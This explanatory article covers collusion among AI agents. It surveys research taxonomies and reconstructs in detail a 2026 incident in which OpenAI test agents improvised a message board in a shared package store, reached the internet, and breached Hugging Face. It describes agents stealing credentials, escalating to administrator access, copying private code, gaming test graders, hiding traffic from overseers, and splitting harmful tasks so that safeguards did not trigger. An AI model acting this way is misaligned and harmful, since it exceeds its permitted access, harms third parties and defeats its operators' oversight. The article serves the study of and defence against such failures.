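# How collusion among AI agents can turn one breach into data theft or system shutdown

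## What collusion among AI agents means and how it can widen a breach

Collusion among AI agents is coordination that their operators did not approve and that works against the interests of those operators or other people. An AI agent is an AI model that completes tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files or call online services. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text about a database, an agent with the right tools can open the database, so its mistakes and misdeeds are a computer security concern.

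Operators often run many copies of one model at the same time. To limit the harm that any copy can do, an operator may place it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agent away from other systems. Few sandboxes are completely closed. For example, an agent that writes software needs ready-made packages of code, so the operator lets its sandbox reach a store of them, which other sandboxes can also reach. A system that several sandboxes can reach is called a shared service. If agents can write to it as well as read from it, two agents with no direct connection can leave data there for each other.

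Most other systems control access with credentials (passwords, tokens and keys). A system checks the credential but often cannot verify who is presenting it, so an agent that finds another user's key may be able to use it. Operators usually guard against this by giving each agent only the access its task needs, a practice called least privilege.

A breach can start with a single unauthorised action, such as an agent using a key that its operator never gave it. The breach escalates when that action leads to wider access, data theft or disruption. This happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated through an unsanctioned message board inside a shared service and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, 2026).

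### Collusion, sanctioned coordination and parallel failure

Most coordination between agents is sanctioned, meaning that their operator chose both the channel and the purpose. For example, an operator might split a programming job among a planner, several coders and a reviewer, and give them a channel for messages. Sanctioned coordination can still be illegal, as when a criminal operator directs a team of agents to attack a hospital's network. Agents can collude even over a channel that their operator provided, if they use it for a purpose the operator did not choose.

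*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists collusion as one of three types of failure, distinguished by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate.

- **Miscoordination** occurs when agents share a goal and still fail to act together. In one experiment the team trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.
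- **Conflict** occurs when agents with different but overlapping goals end up with an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. The exhaustion of a common natural resource is a standard case.
- **Collusion** is cooperation in a setting where people did not want the agents to cooperate.

The textbook example of collusion comes from markets. Many German petrol stations began using algorithms to set prices in 2017, and margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Economists who studied the change inferred that the algorithms had adapted to one another at drivers' expense, which they could do without exchanging messages.

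Sellers must overcome their rivalry before they can collude, but in a breach, copies of one model that do similar tasks for one company may have no rivalry to overcome. Hammond and colleagues also count cooperation between agents with complementary interests as collusion if it is undesirable, and in that case they consider the agents jointly misaligned. They add that it may be hard to ascribe intent to simple systems, and that existing law may not cover what the systems do.

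Several agents can also fail in the same way without any contact, because their failures share a cause. If a hundred copies of a model each come upon the same badly secured server and each open it, the hundred unauthorised actions are not collusion. To tell how much contact contributed to a failure, *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent groups, suggests removing the connection between the agents and running the same test again. If the failure stays much the same, it came from the individual agents. If it becomes rarer or milder, interaction had amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination of agents had produced it.

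This test is awkward to apply to collusion because agents with no connection cannot collude. Yang and colleagues therefore ask for comparisons that preserve the relation between agents when that relation is being studied. Removing the connection can still show how much damage the contact added. After a real incident, nobody can rerun events without the connection, so investigators have to work from the agents' messages, their recorded reasoning and the order in which they acted.

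### Warnings about groups of agents

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025; expanded 2026) starts from the premise that security is "non-compositional", meaning that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Testing each agent alone therefore does not show that the group is safe. The paper lists ten kinds of threat, one of which concerns monitors (the people, programs or models that review agents' conduct and can raise an alarm).

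| Threat | What it means |
|---|---|
| Privacy and information integrity | Agents expose private information as they summarise it and pass it on, even with no attacker present |
| Collusion and exfiltration | Agents hide their coordination, or private data, inside ordinary-looking messages |
| Exploitation | Agents free-ride on others' data and computing power, or monopolise them |
| Swarm attacks | Many agents combine their resources to overwhelm a target or to assemble partial findings |
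| Heterogeneous attacks | Agents with different skills or safeguards complete a harmful task together |
| Oversight attacks | Agents evade or undermine their monitors |
| Cascade attacks | A local failure spreads through connected agents |
| Conflict and social dilemmas | Agents with mixed motives escalate a contest or ruin a common resource |
| Physical and embodied attacks | One compromised robot feeds false sensor data to a whole fleet |
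| Sociotechnical threats | Agents manipulate people on a large scale, for instance with personalised phishing |

They argue that a swarm can overload a system even without an attacker, because a coordinating agent with a legitimate goal may direct other agents towards disruptive actions. They also argue that colluding agents can recruit others, so that defenders face "an expanding coalition" rather than one corrupted agent, and each member may look innocent.

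Schroeder de Witt and colleagues present these as threats that the structure of multi-agent systems makes possible, many of them not yet widely observed. Anderson argues that the 2026 incidents have since confirmed several of them. The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson works, published the report by Hammond and colleagues and has some stake in its predictions proving right, but the break-in at Hugging Face did happen.

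### Four ways a group can enlarge one unauthorised action

The simplest way collusion can widen a breach is for one agent to find a weakness and tell the others, which then don't need the luck or skill to find it themselves. According to Anderson, agents in the OpenAI incident used weaknesses that other agents had passed on, and might have failed without them. Shared stores spread bad information just as readily. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a common memory as a single point of failure, because one poisoned entry can influence dozens of agents that look up similar material.

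Agents can pool the access they already have without discovering anything new. For example, one agent may be able to read customer records but have no internet connection, while another has the connection but no right to the records. Each has only the access its task needs, but together they can send the records out over the internet. For this reason, Yang and colleagues judge a system's security by the authority that someone can reach through its agents, as well as by which agents they can reach. Agents can also use each other's accounts. The UK AI Security Institute reported that copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had used accounts that other agents had created on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It may be hard to establish afterwards who did what. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that most current deployments let agents act under the credentials of a person or an existing service,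 so activity logs do not separate the agent's actions from those of the credential's owner.

Agents that divide up a task and work in parallel can take more actions before the defenders respond. Division of labour also breaks a harmful task into pieces that look harmless, and an agent that sees only one piece may have no view of the whole. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave a harmful web-browsing task to a single agent, which refused it at the planning stage. When they arranged the same model as a coordinator with four specialists, the specialists carried out the parts.

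Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues paired a capable model that had strict safeguards with a weaker model that had few. The pair produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with under 3% for either model alone. In both experiments a person supplied the harmful aim. The experiments show what agents can achieve by dividing such work, but not whether they would divide it on their own initiative.

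Seeing its peers attack can make an agent more willing to do the same, while shared finds and pooled access make it more capable. Anderson cites an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning gave "peers doing it" as grounds for continuing the attack. It is unclear how strong this influence was. Anderson thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat on its task, so the other agents may have given it an excuse more than a motive. An excuse can still widen a breach if it leads an agent to continue when it would otherwise have stopped.

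### Personal data theft and system shutdown

Computer security has three traditional goals. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see information, integrity means that nobody can alter it undetected, and availability means that legitimate users can reach a system when they need it. The two outcomes people fear most from an escalating breach are the theft of personal data, which is a failure of confidentiality, and the shutdown of a system, which is a failure of availability.

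Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a patient's diagnosis or a customer's home address. Credentials and source code are distinct from personal data. An agent that copies a company's access keys may be able to open a database full of customer records, but the theft of the keys does not prove that it copied any records. Being able to reach the records, reading them and copying them elsewhere also have different consequences for the people concerned.

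Agents can also expose private material without stealing it, colluding or intending harm. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe a common failure in which an agent with access to private material writes a summary for an agent with less access, and the summary reveals it.

A system shutdown here means that a system stops serving its legitimate users. An agent may cause one by deleting files the service depends on. A large group of agents may cause one by sending more requests than the service can handle, as many machines do in a distributed denial-of-service attack. Defenders sometimes disconnect a system themselves to contain a breach. Users lose the service in that case too, but an account of the damage should distinguish shutdowns by defenders from those caused directly by agents.

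### How sharing changes the odds: an illustration

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that 1,200 agents work in separate sandboxes, that each has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain flaw, and that one agent's success has no bearing on another's. Each agent misses the flaw with probability 0.999. The chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,200 times, or about 30%, so the chance that at least one finds it is

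$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 0.70.$$

Without communication, an average of 1.2 agents (1,200 × 0.001) find the flaw, so only about one knows about it. A shared channel doesn't change the 70% chance that at least one agent finds the flaw, but once one does, all 1,200 can learn about it. Whether they use it depends on whether they read the channel and on what they are disposed to do.

The effect is far larger when a breach requires two separate flaws. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding each flaw, again independently, a given agent has a one-in-a-million chance of finding both, and the chance that at least one of the 1,200 agents does so is about 0.12%. With a shared channel, different agents can find the two flaws. The chance that the group finds both is 0.70 × 0.70, or about 49%, some 400 times as high.

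The assumption of independence does not hold for real agents. Copies of one model have the same training, so they share much the same habits and blind spots, and their operator may also give them the same instructions and surroundings. Their behaviour varies somewhat because models usually choose their words partly at random, but they tend to succeed and fail together. Hammond and colleagues expect such correlated failures to become a general problem if a few similar models come to power most agents.

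Correlation leaves the average at 1.2 finders but changes how likely a find is and how many agents make it. In the extreme case, either all the copies find the flaw or none does. The chance of any find then drops from 70% to 0.1%, but if the flaw is found, all 1,200 agents know about it without exchanging a message. A milder case is more realistic. Suppose no agent can find the flaw in 99 settings out of 100, and each agent has a 10% chance in the remaining one. The average chance per agent is still 0.1%, but the chance that anyone finds the flaw is now about 1%, and when that happens, about 120 agents find it separately. They can then pass it to the other 1,080 through a shared channel.

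If the average stays the same, correlation makes a find rarer and larger, and it makes testing less informative. An operator who runs a thousand trials in one of the 99 harmless settings will see no failures and learn nothing about the hundredth setting.

The same reasoning applies to what agents do with a flaw once they have it. If one copy reads a message and decides to join in, another copy that reads the same message in a similar situation is more likely to join too. Anderson concludes from the OpenAI incident that when circumstances cause one instance to become misaligned, others are likely to follow, even if none of them pursues a harmful goal in other situations.

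## How OpenAI's isolated test agents began to communicate, May to July 2026

The agents that later broke into Hugging Face were supposed to work alone. OpenAI ran them in separate sandboxes and, for most kinds of training and testing, gave them no way to contact one another. By 13 July 2026, about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages anyway. Their first channel began on 12 May, when one agent left a request for a missing file in a store of software packages. OpenAI erased that channel in early July while repairing the store, and agents built another within three days.

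### Separate sandboxes, one package store

Some of the sandboxed agents had no internet access, while others could read web pages through a service that OpenAI controlled. The agents got software from Artifactory, a commercial package store that OpenAI hosted on its own network. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the store was partly a safety measure, because it kept the sandboxes from connecting directly to public package sites. The store itself did connect to those sites, so it had the internet access that many of the agents lacked.

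The sandboxes kept agents out of one another's files, but all the agents could reach the store. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for it, which let agents save files there as well as download them. The agents that set up the first message board therefore did not have to break into anything, although OpenAI had not given them the credential for that purpose.

Agents could also detect one another before any of them had left a message. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the store did not separate its users' activity, so an agent could see that others were installing packages at the same time. In July one agent noted this in its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and added that it was important. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI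 models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' conduct.

### From a missing file to administrator access

An agent saved a file in the store as early as 20 April, according to OpenAI's records, but OpenAI does not explain why in its report. On 8 May, during training, another agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach without internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to finish it and tried to reach the internet through the store. The attempt failed but left a file there.

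The first message came on 12 May. An agent in another training run needed a file from a protein database that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and left a note in the store asking anyone who found the file to upload it. The agent seems to have doubted that this would work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a plain-language companion to the technical report, reports that its chain of thought raised the idea of a note and added "but likely no".

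From 13 May, other agents exploring the store found such notes and began to write their own. Agents had previously left scattered requests for files, but now they used the store to exchange information. The practice also appeared elsewhere on OpenAI's network. On 17 June, agents held a two-way exchange on a second copy of the store, the first OpenAI could confirm there.

On 13 May, two months before the breach, another agent that needed the same protein file used its ability to read the web to search for it on Hugging Face. It used an access token that belonged to one of the site's users and that someone had already exposed publicly. OpenAI describes no contact between this agent and the one that had left the note, so it apparently used the token without any encouragement from other agents.

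By 26 May, agents had found a flaw that made the store pass their requests on to the internet. OpenAI says they relied partly on information from the message board. It is hard to judge how much the board helped at this stage, because OpenAI dates the first clear case of agents sharing instructions for this technique there to 26 June. Earlier notes may have contained useful clues but not the full method.

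The same day, other agents separately found six exposed Hugging Face tokens through the web-reading service. They used the tokens to create a repository on the site and set up a small relay there for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July breach. An internal team noticed some of the board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI has not said how often such access occurred. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in a letter to the company that it had acknowledged the events of May and June but declined to describe or count them.

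On 26 June, agents taking a test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. In this test, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. The agents found a previously unknown weakness in the store and used it to give their ordinary shared credential administrator rights. Another agent then used that access to create a lasting account. Over the next eight days, agents ran their own commands inside the store and passed commands, results and credentials to one another on the message board.

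Almost all the evidence for these weeks comes from OpenAI. The training runs of May and June fell outside the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, and they saw only one agent's record from before the repair of 6 July. OpenAI believes this agent was the first to gain administrator access. The agent had found a board where agents with different tasks were trying to help one another, and it appeared to discuss instructions from another agent that was coordinating them. The record supports OpenAI's statement that a board existed by late June, but does not establish whether the board helped the agent gain administrator access.

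According to the written reports, OpenAI launched the agents in separate runs, and they found one another through the store. Press coverage sometimes gave the impression that one model had deliberately assembled a team. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, reported on a talk that OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, and wrote that the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself" to tackle its impossible tasks.

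### The outage of 4 July

Late on 4 July the store stopped working. OpenAI attributes the outage to sustained, heavy activity by the agents. The outage was a side effect of that activity. Neither OpenAI's report nor the one by Wijk and colleagues mentions any agent that wanted to shut the store down, and the agents had reason to want it running, since it held their message board and could give them a route to the internet.

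The incident shows that a large group of agents can take down a service without attacking it, as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues had warned. This can happen even to a service the agents depend on. The store was also a working system, and OpenAI had to pause some tests while it investigated.

The outage is weaker evidence about collusion, because many agents that had never exchanged a message could also overload a store by repeatedly sending it requests. The public accounts do not give separate traffic figures for the message board, attempts to reach the internet and ordinary downloads, so it is unclear whether the store would have stayed up if the agents had not communicated.

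It provides even less evidence about whether agents could shut down a hospital's records system or a bank's website, or would try to. The store served OpenAI's own research, and the company reports that the incident as a whole did not affect the availability of its products. Public services that expect hostile traffic usually have defences against overload. Testing how agents would fare against those defences would require a case in which they targeted such a service, or at least used one heavily.

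OpenAI caused part of the downtime itself. On 5 July its staff found the unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control, and they took the store offline to contain the breach. A rebuilt store came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, a little over a day after the original failed. The disruption helped the defenders here. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage prompted the investigation in which OpenAI established that agents had compromised the store. A less active group of agents might have kept its access for longer.

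### How the board disappeared and came back

During the rebuild, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new sandboxes, blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator access, and limited the kinds of requests they could send to the store. It also switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased every message on the board.

OpenAI later said that the message board was cleared as a side effect of the rebuild, although Axios's report that the company "cleared the message board" makes it sound deliberate. OpenAI also said that the leaders handling the incident had not been aware of the board or of the importance of contact between agents. By that account, they were responding only to a security flaw in the store. They fixed the flaw, but thousands of sandboxes still shared the new store, and the models that had learned to use the old one had not changed.

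At first the repair seemed to work. Three attempts to reach the internet through the new store failed around midday on 6 July. OpenAI approved the restart of its cybersecurity tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents over the following days. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues studied began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Six minutes after midnight, agents reached a public website through the store.

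The message board returned later on 8 July, but the two reports give different times. OpenAI puts the first entry at 16:01 UTC. Wijk and colleagues found a small board in use by 17:00 and date the main one to about 23:00. The times may differ because the reports use different events as the start. The agent that founded the main board made test entries in the store about seven hours before it first wrote to other agents, which would place its earliest entries at around 16:00.

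That agent did not know about the smaller board. It had spent hours on a task that it finally judged impossible. It reasoned that some of the many other agents using the store might have the same task or a related one, so it posted a request for ideas. Others soon found the request and worked out how to post messages themselves. In its chain of thought, the founding agent apparently took the sudden activity to mean that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, and it showed little sign of realising that it had prompted them.

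The agents no longer needed the shared credential for any of this. According to Wijk and colleagues, the minimum permissions needed to install packages were also enough to leave a message. The agents could therefore have communicated through this store even if the principle of least privilege had been followed and each had only the access it needed to install packages.

Within three hours of the first request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, including roughly 6,000 files.

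Posting on the board slowed from about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours to about 255 an hour in the next three. Many of the later participants joined when OpenAI started new batches of tests on 10 and 11 July, so the size of the group depended heavily on how many agents the company launched. Participants were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents running, and usually had an impossible task.

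These figures are good estimates but not exact. Wijk and colleagues had a copy of the main board's contents, but it was far too much for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to sort and analyse much of it. They also had to reconstruct many of the times. Agents used several smaller channels as well, some of them outside the store. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the store in that period.

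### Where the habit came from

OpenAI trains its most advanced models to work in teams. When it gives an agent a collaboration tool, the agent can start a few helper agents, divide the work among them and exchange information with them. OpenAI permits this coordination and considers it useful. It says it built the unreleased research model behind most of the July activity partly to advance persistence and collaboration between agents.

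Much of this training is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training adjusts the model to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader scores only the answer, an agent that got the answer from a peer receives the same score as one that worked it out.

OpenAI believes that the unsanctioned communication began when models generalised from the team training. They had learned that working with other agents helps when they have the official tool, and in rare cases they looked for ways to work together without it. This often started innocently, when one agent left a note in a shared system as a memory aid or saved a file there to see how the system worked. A second agent found it, inferred that others were present, and started using the place to collaborate. In an invented example that OpenAI calls highly representative,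 an agent posts its answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. When exchanges like this led to better scores, training reinforced them.

The agents tested in July may also have had practice with the package store in particular. OpenAI notes that its research model was in training during the weeks when the first message board and the route to the internet were both open. Deleting the messages could not undo anything the model had learned from that experience, which may be why the board came back so quickly. Training could have made the founding agent more likely to look for other agents when it was stuck, even if it had no memory of the old board.

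To test its explanation, OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply. This suggests that training rewarded the exchanges that helped agents finish tasks and had little effect on stray notes. If it had rewarded every kind of contact, the overall rate should have risen too.

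The rise may also have come from a general increase in capability during training, since more capable agents are better at finding and using shared systems. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one version of a model with the collaboration tool and another without it, then compare how often each improvises a channel. OpenAI's account relies on a review of past runs, which doesn't allow this comparison. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents accepted requests from their peers, but the inquiry did not cover the origins of the behaviour.

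Some outside evidence comes from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, published on collusion.wiki in September 2026, in which Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers describe about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most of the activity took place on a public but nearly disused German-language wiki for programmers. The agents were doing timed tasks that required looking up facts online, and the researchers believe OpenAI meant them to read the internet but not write to it. They first managed to post on the wiki on 24 May, twelve days after the first note in the package store. They began by listing useful links, and from 16 June they addressed one another directly and shared answers. When a human administrator began deleting their pages, one agent made a backup.

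The posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few in early July. Visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI had first appeared on the wiki the day before, so the researchers infer that the company found the board and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the press reported it. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company called it a case of misalignment similar to others it had already disclosed. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with the Hugging Face incident, and the researchers also think that separate groups of agents were responsible for the two incidents.

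Agents with different tasks adopted the same solution within two weeks of each other, using whatever shared place they could write to. If the groups were separate, the habit did not depend on one badly configured store or one lucky note. This fits OpenAI's theory that training caused the habit, but the wiki can't confirm it, because the researchers could read the agents' posts but not their chains of thought, and they do not know whether the agents were being trained or tested. Several of the people Wijk and colleagues interviewed did say that the models involved in the July incident had generally tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

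## How the breach of Hugging Face grew, 8 to 13 July 2026

The agents regained access to the internet on 8 July 2026, about 16 hours before the first known entry on their new message board. By the afternoon of 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's production machines, the live systems serving its users. They got there through a series of discoveries, many of which they posted on the board for others to use. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of OpenAI's unreleased research model. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

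### From internet access to the first secrets

Internet access let the agents look on Hugging Face for material about their tests, though it did not in itself give them a way to breach the site. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had founded the main board came across a restricted dataset there. The dataset held recordings of another AI model attempting CyberGym, a security test that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. The agent could not open it, so it asked on the board for Hugging Face credentials.

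Agents were also gaining a better place to work from. Earlier that morning, one of them had posted a key and instructions for a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company. Within five hours agents were running code in it, and by evening two of them had full control. Agents could already reach the internet through the package store, but only with limited kinds of request. The rented sandbox let them run whole programs and reach Hugging Face when other routes failed.

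An agent called 38148c responded to the request for credentials. According to OpenAI, on the morning of 10 July it found 14 users' credentials exposed in a public dataset on Hugging Face. After confirming that they gave write access to the site, it posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues, who had not seen OpenAI's report when they wrote theirs, mention only two working credentials. Neither account explains the difference. One credential would have been enough to upload files in another user's name.

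The credentials gave the agents the rights of ordinary users, which did not include access to Hugging Face's internal systems. Agents spent the rest of the day requesting access to private datasets. They got a few approvals, but the site rejected some requests as bot traffic.

At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, 38148c got a production server to disclose private files containing credentials for Hugging Face's own systems. It could not yet run commands there, but the disclosure turned the misuse of a few accounts into a breach of the company. Within half an hour the stolen credentials were on the message board, and another agent soon repeated the technique and posted a working version. Over the following hours, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about a fifth to more than 90%.

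Some of the newcomers could now get data without finding any weakness themselves. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset for testing AI models. Another agent used a shared credential to obtain keys to cloud storage, then reported on the board that the keys worked.

### From one server to several clusters

Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face around noon on 11 July. Many tried to run their own commands on its machines, which would give them far more control than reading what a server disclosed. An agent called JAN183411 succeeded at about 16:00.

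Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for the site, and they gained full control of at least one underlying machine. One agent wrote a tool that let other agents send commands to the compromised workers and collect the results. That evening, agents in a separate test run read some of these results without connecting to the workers.

Agents found keys to other parts of the company on the captured workers. Between 19:30 and 21:10, they found a key to Hugging Face's source code and another to its private network, and confirmed that a stolen token worked on its staff messaging platform. Around midnight, an agent used another credential to gain high-level access to a cluster, a group of machines that run as one system. OpenAI describes this access as "administrator-equivalent" but also "read-only", which suggests the agent could see what an administrator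 could see but had not shown it could change anything. Agents did make changes in two connected clusters by starting their own programs there. OpenAI says agents took less than 13 hours to get from running code in a single worker to having high-level access in several clusters.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators were gone. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect an outside process killed them.

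The remaining agents continued to expand the breach. On 12 July they copied a private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes and collected credentials for Hugging Face's production database, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. That night they joined Hugging Face's private network with the key that agents had found more than a day earlier, and by 00:50 on 13 July they had downloaded four private code repositories.

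The pace dropped after 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face reconstructed 7,677 actions on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Some of the largest thefts came after this peak, because the keys collected on 11 July still worked when many of the agents had gone. The total of about 17,600 actions includes more than attacks on Hugging Face's machines, because the company worked from logs it had recovered from the rented sandbox. Of these actions, 3,779 took place on 9 July, the day before 38148c posted its credentials.

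On 13 July agents also altered a private code repository and proposed a change to its code, but the change never reached Hugging Face's released software. The company cut off their access that day. One agent assumed the resulting error came from maintenance or an overloaded service and decided to wait for the service to recover.

### Solo finds and shared ones

Accounts of the breach differ on how much of it they attribute to one agent. Hugging Face's technical timeline refers to "the agent", and OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to one copy of its research model. Wijk and colleagues matched messages with the agents that wrote them, and they attribute the first disclosure of secrets and the first running of code to different agents. These accounts can all be right if one agent repeated steps that others had discovered and then went further.

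A single agent, 38148c, both found the exposed credentials and, 19 hours later, extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face. But it had started looking because the board's founder had asked for credentials. Agents could also make the same discovery independently. On 9 July, two of them gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes, several hours apart.

JAN183411's success is harder to credit to one agent, because many others had been working on the same problem that day and, according to OpenAI's records, an agent had already confirmed the technique without running a command. The technique alone also did not get agents much further. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent used it to run code on a different worker, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider access and for stored secrets. The agents that got further had keys from elsewhere in the company. In one case, agents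 took secrets from Hugging Face's clusters, encrypted them and left them in a public place, where agents from other test runs downloaded and decrypted them.

It is unclear whether one agent, given enough time, could have completed the whole breach. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent could not have reached alone. However, their examples come mostly from the agents' attempts to deceive the test's scoring system, and they acknowledge needing more experiments to judge how hard each milestone was.

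According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), agents had already misused Hugging Face users' tokens in May, and researchers who reviewed the activity found that the agents had also probed the site itself for vulnerabilities. Sharing among agents may explain why the July attempt got so much further, but so may the number of agents OpenAI was running on security tests by then, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

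### The data the agents took

The agents stole data, but public accounts differ in how they describe the theft. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. The disclosure reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. The company was still checking whether customers or partners had lost data.

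Hugging Face was more specific in the technical timeline it published on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary. According to the summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym, and the only customer records they read were "operational metadata tied to search queries against the dataset server".

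OpenAI's main account mentions access to "limited internal data", but its table of events calls the copying on 13 July "large-scale exfiltration". The two phrases seem to describe different things. The material copied on 13 July was source code and encrypted data belonging to an internal Hugging Face software project, while the agents are known to have read few customer records.

Wijk and colleagues write that agents shared "several private database records" on the message board. These may well be the search records that Hugging Face described, since OpenAI says that captured workers returned a limited set of results from the dataset server's database. The match is uncertain because Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the extent of the compromise and relied on the two companies for some technical details. Some of the records may have been test material, since OpenAI (2026) said in an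 early statement on 21 July that its models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database.

| Material | What agents did with it | Bearing on personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Private CyberGym files | Copied them, including archives of 16 and 731 megabytes | No account mentions any |
| Rows from private datasets | Read selected rows and put some in public datasets | The examples concern tests of AI models |
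| Search records | Read them | Could identify users if they include account names or network addresses |
| Four private code repositories | Copied them, at least one with its full history | Histories usually contain contributors' names and email addresses |
| Staff messaging platform | Gained access with stolen tokens | No account says which messages, if any, they read |
| Production database | Obtained credentials and mapped its servers | No account describes bulk copying of customer records |

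None of these sources describes agents taking customers' home addresses, payment details or private messages. The agents were looking for information about their tests and had little use for such data. But code repositories normally record who made each change, so the stolen history probably included some employees' names and work email addresses. Hugging Face did not say in its summary whether the search records could identify anyone.

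The agents could reach much more data than investigators know they read. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the reviewed logs does not prove that nothing left. The logs were also hard to read because the agents had encrypted much of their traffic, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of it. Agents put some private rows into public datasets, where outsiders could have seen them. The available evidence shows no large theft of personal data but cannot rule out smaller losses.

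The UK and EU rules on reporting personal data breaches apply to an intrusion by an AI agent as they would to one by a person, according to *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer.

### The unused power to delete machines

During the attack, one agent obtained a key to a cloud management service that could reboot or delete Hugging Face's running worker machines. In its chain of thought, it noted that this was not part of its task and posed "huge ethical risks", and decided to hold back. It stayed in the attack and kept using its stolen Hugging Face credentials. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, it never rebooted or deleted anything.

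No account reports that agents caused an outage at Hugging Face. One agent had the means to cause one deliberately but chose not to. The outage of OpenAI's package store a week earlier had been a side effect. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and apologised for "any disruption", so its response may have interrupted some services.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited to one agent's reasoning. The agents also had a practical reason to leave the machines running, because they were searching them for information. They were less careful inside their own tests, where some agreed to crash the programs they were supposed to attack if the result might help the group.

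It is not known whether other agents had the same key. If 100 agents had such a key and each independently had a 99% chance of not using it, the chance that none of them would use it would be about 37%.

### Intrusions into OpenAI's own systems

Agents also attacked the infrastructure they ran on, although OpenAI says these actions did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face. From 9 July, they tried to complete their tests by replacing a trusted CyberGym program in the package store with a version they controlled. They made the substitution, but OpenAI found no evidence that any of its systems ran the altered program. On 13 July, as they were losing access to Hugging Face, agents regained administrator access to the package store.

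Six days later, agents in a separate test run, copies of a different unreleased model, built on that access. They found a signing key and other material from the earlier activity in a part of the store that anyone with access could read, and used these to make themselves administrators again. Later agents could thus benefit from what earlier agents had found without any contact with them. This alone hardly counts as collusion, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the earlier agents had left the material for successors. The message board was also still there. Wijk and colleagues saw signs that a later wave of agents had rediscovered it after 13 July, but did not investigate.

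On 19 July the agents gained full administrative control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud and read 956 secrets from the service where the company stores passwords and keys. These included master keys to the package store and credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also created public entry points that could have exposed a small part of the research network to internet traffic. At 17:34 UTC they solved their assigned security exercise, three minutes before OpenAI's staff began stopping the tests.

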